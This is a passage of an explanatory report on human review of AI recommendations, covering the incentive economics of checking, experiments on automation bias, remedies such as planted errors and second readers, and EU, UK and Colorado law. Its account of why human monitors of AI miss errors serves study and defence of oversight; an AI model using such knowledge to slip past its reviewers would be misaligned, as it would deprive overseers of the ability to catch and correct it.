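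A better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions. Suppose a catch is worth $25 to the reviewer, so that checking pays when the AI errs in more than 8 percent of cases. If the AI errs in 10 percent, she checks and halves the errors to 5 percent. If the supplier reduces the AI's error rate to 7 percent, she stops checking, and all 7 percent get through. This assumes that her checks never lead to a wrong override. The AI's error rate has to fall below 5 percent before fewer errors get through than with the original AI.

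The reviewer considers only what she gains from catching an error, although most of the harm from an error falls on other people. If a wrongly refused claim costs a patient $10,000, the AI errs in 1 percent of cases, and a check catches half of those errors, each check prevents $50 of harm on average for $1 of effort. But if catching an error is worth $20 to the reviewer, she gains an average of 10 cents per check, so she skips it.

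Her employer may not want her to check either, since the employer does not necessarily bear the patient's loss. A law could make the employer liable for some of that loss. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh conclude from a theoretical model that holding an AI's operators liable, rather than its developers, can be desirable only if it leads the operators to monitor the system.

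### Why paying for accuracy becomes expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School modelled the problem of an employer trying to pay for checks in 2025, and called their result the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises it for managers, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives it as a special case of a more general theorem.

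In the model, the AI fails rarely and unpredictably, checking takes effort, and the employer cannot see how much effort the worker makes. The employer therefore pays her for accuracy, but a worker who just submits the AI's answers will also be accurate nearly all the time. The main result is that the pay needed to keep her checking rises as the AI improves, in inverse proportion to its error rate.

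Paying for correct decisions is so expensive because the employer also pays for all those the AI would have got right without the reviewer. The simple inequality does not show this. If the employer paid only for caught errors, a $200 bonus would be due once in every 200 checks and cost $1 per case on average. The table applies this reasoning to the earlier figures.

| | AI errs in 10% of cases | AI errs in 1% of cases |
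|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions without checking | 90% | 99% |
| Correct decisions with checking | 95% | 99.5% |
| Bonus per correct decision that makes checking worth $1 | $20 | $200 |
| Average bonus paid per case | $19 | $199 |
| Cost of an error above which the employer gains by paying | $380 | $39,800 |

In the last row, the AI errs in 1 percent of cases and a check prevents an error once in 200 cases, so at $199 a case the employer spends $39,800 for each error prevented. That is about a hundred times as much as with the worse AI, because each check catches a tenth as many errors and costs ten times as much in bonuses. If an error costs less than $39,800, the employer loses money by paying for checks this way and should stop. Yet a check takes only $1 of effort, so the organisation would still benefit from checks whenever an error costs more than $200.

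According to Wharton, an organisation in this position may rationally rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, delay adopting it, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

The employer has some ways around the problem. It could pay only for catches, but then a reviewer could collect every bonus by overriding every recommendation, unless she was also penalized for wrong overrides. A $200 fine for each wrong decision would motivate her as strongly as the bonus, but few people would take such a job. Yin and colleagues rule out fines by assuming that pay is never negative. The employer could also let the bonus replace part of her salary, and then the table would overstate the extra cost.

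More elaborate bonuses, such as a prize for a flawless batch, might also help. Yin and colleagues prove that the cost still grows without limit as the AI improves under any rule based only on accuracy, but their lower bound grows much more slowly than the cost of a flat bonus. When the AI's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the lower bound doubles for a worker who is indifferent to risk, while the cost of a flat bonus rises tenfold. They propose planting cases that the AI gets wrong, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often it errs naturally.

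In Bastani and Cachon's analysis, an AI that is predictably weak at some tasks is also better than one that is equally reliable at everything. If an AI errs in 1 percent of all cases, and those errors all fall within a recognisable tenth of the cases, its error rate in that tenth is 10 percent. The employer could then pay the $20 bonus on those cases and leave the rest unchecked. Cachon adds in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that making inspection faster or easier will help. This lowers c in the inequality.

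### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* reports that the economist Susan Athey and two colleagues argued in 2020, before the contracting model, that improving an AI can harm a firm if people respond by putting in less effort. They also argued that a firm may sometimes do better to leave people in charge so that they pay attention.

The best-known test is Dell'Acqua's 2022 field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and gave each 44 applications for a software engineering job, nearly 8,000 reviews in all. The recruiters had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so each decision had a right answer.

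Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, a "bad" AI that was about 75 percent accurate, a "good" AI that was about 85 percent accurate, or an AI with perfect predictions. He told them how accurate their AI was, and they practised on 12 applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI. The results cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

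| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct yes/no decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Accuracy on a ten-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The difference in time between the two imperfect AIs is clear, but the difference in accuracy is much less certain. On yes/no decisions, accuracy differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On the ten-point scale, which also counts how confident recruiters were, the difference was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

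The title also describes the results poorly. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so the good AI does not seem to have made them inattentive. The bad AI made people slower, but the groups' clicks to open sections of each application did not differ detectably.

The accuracy bonus of up to $20 can hardly explain the extra ten seconds. If it rose evenly over the 32 applications, each correct decision was worth about 60 cents. A check that had an even chance of catching any error would then have earned recruiters an average of roughly 8 cents with the bad AI and 5 cents with the good one. Recruiters with the perfect AI had almost nothing to gain from checking, because Dell'Acqua had told them it was right more than 99 percent of the time, but they still rejected about 15 percent of its recommendations.

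Recruiters followed the bad AI's recommendations 53 percent of the time and the good AI's 74 percent. Combined with the accuracy figures, these rates imply that recruiters caught about 95 percent of the bad AI's errors and about half of the good AI's. The 95 percent figure is hard to believe, because recruiters misjudged more than a quarter of the applications when working alone. "Following" may therefore have meant something other than giving the same yes or no.

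Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the good AI would have scored 85 percent if the recruiters had accepted all its recommendations. Their involvement lowered the score by 11 points, mostly because they rejected good advice. Recruiters with the good AI still did slightly better than those with no AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Collins also quotes a popular account of the experiment, in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which incorrectly reports that they did worse.

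Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results about time. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. In 2026, HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still cited the study as a 2022 working paper.

The closest later test supports only part of the theory. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid online participants to judge whether statements were true and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but this reduced their accuracy only a little, and more precise AI information still helped them overall. So there is fairly good evidence that people adjust their effort to the AI, but only weak evidence that a better AI makes the final decisions worse.

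### When reviewers look and still miss

Even reviewers who try hard can miss errors when errors are rare, because people who seldom find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images resembling X-rayed luggage for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe and others later found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners.

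An AI's mistakes are the rare targets its reviewer has to find. Explanations based on incentives and on attention both imply that she will catch a smaller share of them as the AI improves, but they differ on what would help. If she skips checks because they aren't worth the effort, a large enough reward should get her to check again. If she checks and still misses the error, a reward may make her try harder without helping her see it.

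*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a study of incentives and reliance on AI, cites meta-analytic evidence that financial incentives improve performance, partly by changing where people put their effort. That evidence comes from traditional settings, not from people reviewing AI recommendations. Pay can also help people find rare targets in some conditions. In a 2009 laboratory study, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona found that higher rewards for finding targets made up for their rarity, though this may not hold over a long shift of reading files.

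An employer can get some idea of which problem it has from its records. Reviewers who see no point in checking will leave files unopened and finish quickly. Those whose attention fails may open every file, spend a normal amount of time on it and still miss the error. A minimum time per case might help with unopened files, but it would do little for reviewers who already read them.

Under both explanations, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors from an AI that errs once in 100 cases than they did in experiments with frequent planted errors, such as the mammography one.

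### When less checking is sensible

Checking a better AI less can be efficient. If the AI errs in 1 percent of cases and an error costs everyone concerned $50 in total, a $1 check prevents at most 50 cents of harm, so skipping it is the right choice for society as well as for the reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the model in their fact-checking experiment, the best possible division of work between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

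The argument fails if the errors that remain are the costly ones. Suppose an AI makes $50 mistakes in 9 percent of cases and $10,000 mistakes in 1 percent, so the expected harm is $104.50 per case. An upgrade that removes all the $50 mistakes cuts the error rate by 90 percent but the harm by only about 4 percent. A reviewer who goes by the error rate will conclude that she can check less.

It also fails when errors are correlated. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that copies of the same AI agent, working within and across firms, may make the same mistakes, which then do not average out. Suppose a fault leads a hiring AI to reject 100 good applicants from one college. A recruiter who catches and reports one of these errors could save the other 99 applicants, which is worth far more to the organisation than correcting a single decision, but any bonus she receives will probably count it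 as only one correction. An error rate measured before the fault appeared would also give her no reason to look for it.

Finally, an average error rate can hide errors concentrated in one group. If an AI errs in 1 percent of cases overall, but all its errors concern a group that makes up 5 percent of applicants, that group's error rate is 20 percent. Checking the group's files would be worthwhile if catching an error was worth more than $10 to the reviewer, but if she goes by the overall rate, she would put that threshold at $200. She would first have to know which group it was, and the hiring experiments suggest that one reviewer seldom sees enough cases to find out.

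## Which ways of organising review have been tested

An organisation that cannot afford to pay reviewers enough to make them check the AI's recommendations can instead hide each recommendation until the reviewer has judged the case, make overrides harder, choose different reviewers, or send reviewers only some of the cases.

Any of these changes can affect how often reviewers override correct recommendations, as well as how often they catch errors. If an AI errs in one case in ten, a change that raises the catch rate by nine percentage points and the false override rate by one point leaves overall accuracy unchanged.

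### Judging before seeing the AI

In the human-first order, the reviewer commits to a decision before she sees the AI's, which also draws her attention to any disagreement. Psychologists call this a "cognitive forcing function", a way of making people think at the moment they decide.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such methods on 199 online participants. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing methods, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

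The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient. The middle row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing methods more than tripled the catch rate, but the rate stayed well below what people achieved without the AI. The methods also seem to have made participants reject more correct suggestions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. If the AI had erred in only 10 percent of questions and participants had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered their accuracy by two or three points. The results combine all three methods, so they don't isolate the effect of answering first.

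*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, reports a more direct test. The figures here come from Neely's summary in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026). Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90 percent to 60, then 50, then 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. Only 12.5 percent volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 percent said so when asked directly.

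One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the final block they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so these figures are also catch rates. They don't measure false overrides, because there were no correct recommendations to override.

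The result does not establish that judging first does harm. Each group had only 24 physicians if the groups were equal in size. Neely reports no significance test for the difference. The researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the final block, and this confusing material may have caused part of the fall in accuracy. More than a third of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems do.

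Even so, the trial suggests that judging before seeing the AI's recommendation is not a reliable remedy. It can preserve a correct judgment, but it doesn't help a doctor who would have misheard the heart sound anyway. People also abandon judgments they have already made, as the data analysts working with Anthropic's coding agent often did when its answer differed from theirs.

Having the person judge first has worked better when the AI's job is to catch the person's mistakes. In the German mammography programme, the alerts that led to 204 cancer diagnoses appeared only after a radiologist had judged the scan normal. In the heart-sound trial, by contrast, physicians were supposed to catch the AI's errors.

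Judging first also requires the reviewer to judge every case in full before she sees the AI's recommendation, so an employer that bought the AI to save her time will save little of it.

### Making the reviewer supply a correction

Some organisations require a reviewer who rejects the AI's output to enter the right answer. This gives the organisation a usable correction, and the extra work may discourage careless overrides. But it also makes agreeing with the AI the easier choice.

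In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of requiring reviewers to correct the figures they mark as wrong. The 2,784 online participants each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the researchers had prepared but presented as extracted from it by an AI. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The results cover the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong and three were right.

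The typing requirement lowered both the catch rate and the false override rate. The published abstract mentions only the lower catch rate, but the 2025 preprint also reports slightly higher accuracy with the requirement (68 percent against 66 percent), though the difference was not significant after adjustment for participants' characteristics. Because most of the figures were wrong, accuracy could rise only if the false override rate fell by more than the catch rate did. With a more accurate AI, the same changes in the two rates would raise accuracy more.

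However, one unusual table may account for much of the benefit. The AI's figure for BlackBerry was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge of emissions accounting, and 79 percent of participants rejected it. The set contained only three correct figures, so anything that discouraged people from rejecting this one would noticeably lower the false override rate.

Whether participants caught an error depended far more on the type of error than on how the researchers organised the review. Participants caught 82 percent of figures with a mistake such as swapped digits, about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31 percent of those that broke the rules for what to count. An employer could probably help reviewers catch more errors by teaching them these rules than by changing the form they fill in.

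Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge whether the AI is right and another supply the correction, so that rejecting a figure creates no extra work for the first person. They did not test this. It would probably lead reviewers to catch some errors they would otherwise miss, but also to override some correct figures.

The researchers also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate tenth, but this had no meaningful effect. The offer was worth an expected 7.5 pence to an average participant, so the result is weak evidence about incentives large enough to make checking worthwhile.

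### Choosing sceptical reviewers

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Beck and colleagues found that those with less favourable attitudes missed fewer of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more of its correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

Sceptics had an advantage in this experiment partly because more than half of the AI's figures were wrong, so an employer with a more accurate AI might not gain by choosing them as reviewers. Suppose sceptics catch ten percentage points more of an AI's errors than other people do, but wrongly override five points more of its correct recommendations. If four in seven of the AI's figures are wrong, as in this experiment, sceptics are 3.6 points more accurate than other people. If the AI errs in one case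 in 20, they are more than four points less accurate.

The experiment also compared people who already held different attitudes, and they may have differed in other ways the researchers did not measure. Beck and colleagues recommend a diverse group of reviewers rather than a group of sceptics. That seems sensible where several people review similar cases, because the employer can compare their decisions and investigate disagreements.

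### Helping reviewers question an AI they trust

Reviewers who know that an AI is usually right have good reason to believe it before they examine a case. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to help such reviewers find the AI's mistakes.

In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave their own answer, questioned a chatbot about it, and then answered again. The model behind the chatbot had got exactly three of each participant's four questions right when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, which were meant to make them consider that the other answer might be correct.

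Participants who read both arguments were right more often on the questions the model had got wrong, and the researchers found no corresponding loss on the questions it had got right. This is the most encouraging result among these remedies, but it comes from an exploratory analysis. Overall accuracy was 73 percent with the arguments and 69 percent without them, and the planned tests showed no significant benefit. The model alone scored 75 percent.

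Participants in the two groups together correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a catch rate of 37.5 percent. Not all of these were real catches, because in 20 cases the chatbot supported the correct answer during the conversation, although the model had got it wrong earlier. In 40 others, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions will not work on a model whose mistakes are consistent. The totals also imply that participants were wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, which is more than the 72 model errors they avoided.

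The second study gave people much more time. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. They saw an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received an AI-written list of points to check.

The list did not help. Freelancers who had it scored 73 percent and those who did not scored 74 percent, with no significant difference on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Experts judged only about 40 percent of the suggested points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Each freelancer did roughly 16 hours of research, yet on average they scored slightly below the 75 percent they would have got by accepting every answer.

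Researching GPT-4's answer also made freelancers more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence whenever they confirmed any claim in its argument. If a wrong argument contains five true statements and one false one, a reviewer who checks three at random has an even chance of finding only true statements, and may then trust the conclusion more. More time for checking will not help much unless she knows which claim the conclusion depends on.

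The researchers also recruited ten people who did the research without AI. They averaged 73 percent, about the same as the freelancers, but their scores varied more. Two scored 90 and 88 percent, better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50 and 58 percent. The group was too small for a firm conclusion and was recruited separately, but the AI may have held back the best performers and helped the weakest.

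### Giving each case to either the AI or a person

An organisation could also ask people to review only some cases. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had an AI estimate the probability that each statement was true, and investigated which statements it should decide alone.

Let x be the AI's estimate. If its estimates are well calibrated, so that 80 percent of the statements it rates at 80 percent are true, then the AI alone will be right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers measured how often people were right when they saw each value of x, and called this V(x). The rule is then to give a statement to a person only if:

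**V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)**

When the AI's estimate was 50 percent, the AI alone would be right half the time, but people were right 62 percent of the time. In the first stage, with 1,501 participants, people did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33 and 69 percent. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow the AI.

The researchers then tested several ways of organising review on 2,000 new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided, which count as zero.

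| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

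Dividing the statements between people and the AI was more accurate than using either alone, and took less than half as long as having people decide everything. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best possible way of combining participants' answers with the AI's estimates would have scored 75.3 percent, so more elaborate cooperation could have added little.

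Participants spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50 percent, but they failed to match the AI on clear cases mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29 percent were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting participants to weight the AI's estimates correctly would add only 0.1 points.

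Advising these participants to trust the AI more would therefore not have addressed their main problem. Radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment had the opposite problem. They judged their own information about right but gave the AI's too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. An employer would need to find out which problem its own reviewers have before deciding how to train them.

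Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about, and sending people the rest, improves accuracy by preventing reviewers from overriding correct recommendations. But nobody can then catch the AI's confident errors, so the arrangement is worthwhile only while that confidence is justified. When the fault in Allegheny County's child protection tool produced wrong scores, hotline staff partly compensated because they still looked at each report. If the tool had decided the apparently clear cases alone, nobody would have been there to compensate. Organisations that divide cases this way should therefore still send people a random sample of the clear ones.

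The researchers predict that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, would score 86.4 percent alone, and that dividing the cases between people and the AI would add only 0.3 percentage points. The rule would send about 14 percent of statements to people, compared with 46 percent for the older model in the experiment. If people decided every statement with the AI's estimate in front of them, accuracy would be 83 percent.

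Reviewers may prefer to concentrate on some cases. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline marks or the AI's known weaknesses, but the researchers did not measure whether this caught more errors.

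### Planting errors

Airports have long struggled to keep screeners alert for threats they almost never see. Many now use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns immediately whether she has found a planted threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes three purposes: making threats more frequent, giving screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, and measuring their performance. Screeners who score below a set standard may have to retrain.

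An employer could do the same by inserting files with known wrong recommendations, as Yin and colleagues proposed. Suppose these files raised the share with errors from 1 to 5 percent, and a reviewer got the same reward for catching a planted error as a real one. Checking would then be worthwhile for her if each catch were worth $40 to her, down from $200 in the earlier example.

Laboratory experiments reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* provide some evidence that planting targets helps people find rare ones. The experiments also examined whether the benefit depends on feedback and whether it extends to targets that look different from the planted ones, which matters because an employer can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about.

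Planting test cases may also increase false overrides. If it overcomes screeners' reluctance to report rare threats, they should find more threats but also raise more false alarms. An organisation would need to plant correct recommendations with known answers too, or it could mistake a general increase in overrides for an improvement.

Planted errors measure a whole team's performance better than one reviewer's. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data to get a large enough sample, and using a large, representative library of threats. If a reviewer's true catch rate is 50 percent, a test with 20 planted errors will often give a result anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. With 100 planted errors, the usual range narrows to between 40 and 60 percent, but if one file in 100 contains a planted error, the reviewer has to review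 10,000 files to see that many.

The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real mistakes. If the emissions researchers had planted only figures with swapped digits, they would have measured a catch rate of 82 percent and never learned that participants missed most of the errors that broke the counting rules. Evidence from baggage screening isn't enough to establish how well planting errors works for files like these, because a gun in an X-ray image is much easier to define than a bad hiring recommendation.

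### Second readers, warnings and accountability

An independent second reader judges the case without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. In the worked example with 100 files, reviewers without the AI were right on 14 of the 20 files it got wrong and misjudged 18 of the 80 it got right. A second reader who was equally accurate would disagree with the AI on 32 files. Someone has to settle those disagreements, and the outcome depends on whether that person can tell the 14 AI errors from the 18 false alarms.

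In the British mammogram experiment, readers found far more of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it. This indirectly supports keeping the second reader away from the AI, but it does not show how a pair of readers would have performed. An independent reading of every case doubles the human work, so an organisation might reserve it for a random sample or for decisions that would do the most harm if wrong.

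Warning reviewers that the machine can be wrong costs much less. But the students in the flight simulator and the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers were all warned, and many still relied on the machine when it was wrong. So a general warning does not remove automation bias. These experiments cannot show whether it reduces the bias, because every participant was warned.

A short lesson may not do much better. Puppart and Aru found, according to the title of their preprint, that a short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance. The preprint is listed in *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching module about the Greek grading experiment. Warnings about particular recommendations, like the traffic-light ratings shown to doctors using ChatGPT, are more promising.

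Accountability can encourage careful checking when reviewers have to answer for every decision, but it can encourage agreement with the AI when they have to answer only for overrides, as the Polish job counsellors did. Bail judges facing a competitive election likewise became more willing to follow recommendations to detain people.

Both cases suggest that scrutinising only overrides, or only one kind of mistake, will distort decisions, though neither is a controlled test of holding people who review AI recommendations accountable. An organisation could reduce this risk by asking reviewers to justify a random sample of their decisions, including those that agreed with the AI. That would take more time, and reviewers might just repeat the AI's reasons.

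The table shows the effects of these remedies on both kinds of error. Where the evidence is indirect, it gives the most likely direction.

| Remedy | Evidence | Catches | False overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing methods, including judging first | Buçinca and colleagues | Up from 8% to 27% | Up about 5 points |
| Judging first | Heart-sound trial, from Neely | 52%, against 65% with the AI first; may be chance | Not measurable in the final block |
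| Typing in a correction | Beck and colleagues | Down | Down |
| Choosing sceptics | Beck and colleagues, correlation only | Up | Up |
| Arguments for both answers | Recchia and colleagues, exploratory | Up | No clear change |
| List of points to research | Recchia and colleagues | No clear change | No clear benefit |
| AI decides clear cases | Agarwal and colleagues | None on those cases | None on those cases |
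| Planted errors | Laboratory searches and airport practice | Probably up | Probably up |
| Second reader without the AI | Indirect, from mammography | Probably up | Depends on who settles disagreements |
| General warnings | Indirect, from several experiments | Many errors still missed | Unknown |
| Accountability for overrides | Indirect, from courts and job centres | Probably down | Probably down |

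## What the law counts as meaningful review, and what reformers propose

A law that relies on human review has to define it, because otherwise an employer could comply by having someone click "approve" on every recommendation. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Colorado and California all define it by what the reviewer knows, what she looks at and whether she can change the outcome. None of their definitions requires evidence that reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce.

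### Decisions based "solely" on a machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

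Read literally, the word "solely" would let an employer avoid the article by adding a clerk who approves every output. Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidelines in 2018. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if a person routinely applies automated profiles without influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

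These conditions cover most of the fourth premise of the argument for human review, that the reviewer has the means to override the AI, and part of the first, that she could judge the case herself. They assume the second premise, although the British radiologists who read mammograms with AI met these conditions and still missed many cancers that they had found without it.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having decided anything, and the lender would be unable to explain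 the score.

The ruling makes the score's influence matter more than the presence of a person, which is an improvement. But influence is hard to prove without comparing decisions made with and without the AI, and few courts will ever see such a comparison. The German court that referred the case noted that a low score led to refusal almost every time, and courts will probably keep inferring heavy reliance from this kind of frequent agreement. That helps applicants whose reviewers approve scores without checking them, but courts will sometimes wrongly find heavy reliance when a careful reviewer agreed with an accurate score.

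### Awareness and the second pair of eyes

The EU's AI Act regulates both the design and the use of AI systems. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI, which includes software that filters job applications, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

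Making people aware of automation bias does little to prevent it, as the warned students in the flight simulator showed. A supplier that put a warning on every screen might make users aware of the bias without helping them resist it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so it provides no test of whether such warnings work.

When AI identifies people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the Act forbids anyone to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer catches half of the false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of the false matches will get past both. But the software tends to mismatch people who look alike, and the same lookalikes may fool both reviewers. If so, nearly half could get through. Requiring both to agree also means rejecting more true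 matches. If each reviewer independently rejects one true match in ten, the pair will reject 19 in every 100.

If the second check would be disproportionate, the Act lets EU or national law waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

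### Britain: involvement, and what an official must find out

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been free to make most such decisions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires organisations that make these decisions to tell the person affected, let her make representations, provide human intervention and let her contest the result.

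An employer whose reviewers do little can therefore admit that its decisions are automated and offer these safeguards. This is more honest than keeping a reviewer in name only, but employers have less reason to admit automation under the EU's stricter rule.

The Act does not define "meaningful", though it requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision by profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations. In its guidance on AI, the data protection regulator says that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's public-sector innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises organisations to keep following the regulator's guidance and the case law because the legal position on human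 review is still developing.

LOTI also points out that automated decisions must comply with equality and administrative law. Administrative law still applies when a human takes the decision. In *Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* describes this duty of inquiry as a long-recognised part of public law. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson applies the duty to councils that use AI, and warns that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where the key inputs came from or how good they were.

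So a housing officer who reads the whole file and signs the refusal herself may satisfy the data protection test and still act unlawfully, if neither she nor her council ever asked how often the score in the file is wrong. This argument goes further than any definition of human involvement because, under it, the official has to find out how reliable the advice is.

In its 2020 *Bridges* ruling on facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty by failing to find out whether their software was biased by race or sex. An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software, partly because people also make mistakes in identification.

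A court will normally enforce the duty of inquiry only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, and the person affected has to bring the case. The duty applies only to public bodies, so it does not protect most job applicants.

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado's new law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers a tool that "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, home, education, loan, insurance, health care or essential public services. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law still covers the tool when a human makes the decision, if the tool influenced that person.

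On 19 November 2026, the state's attorney general adopted rules for determining whether a tool influenced an employer's decision. The recruitment writer Matt Staney quotes them in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). If a tool scores, ranks, classifies or recommends a person, and the employer looks at the output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

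In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

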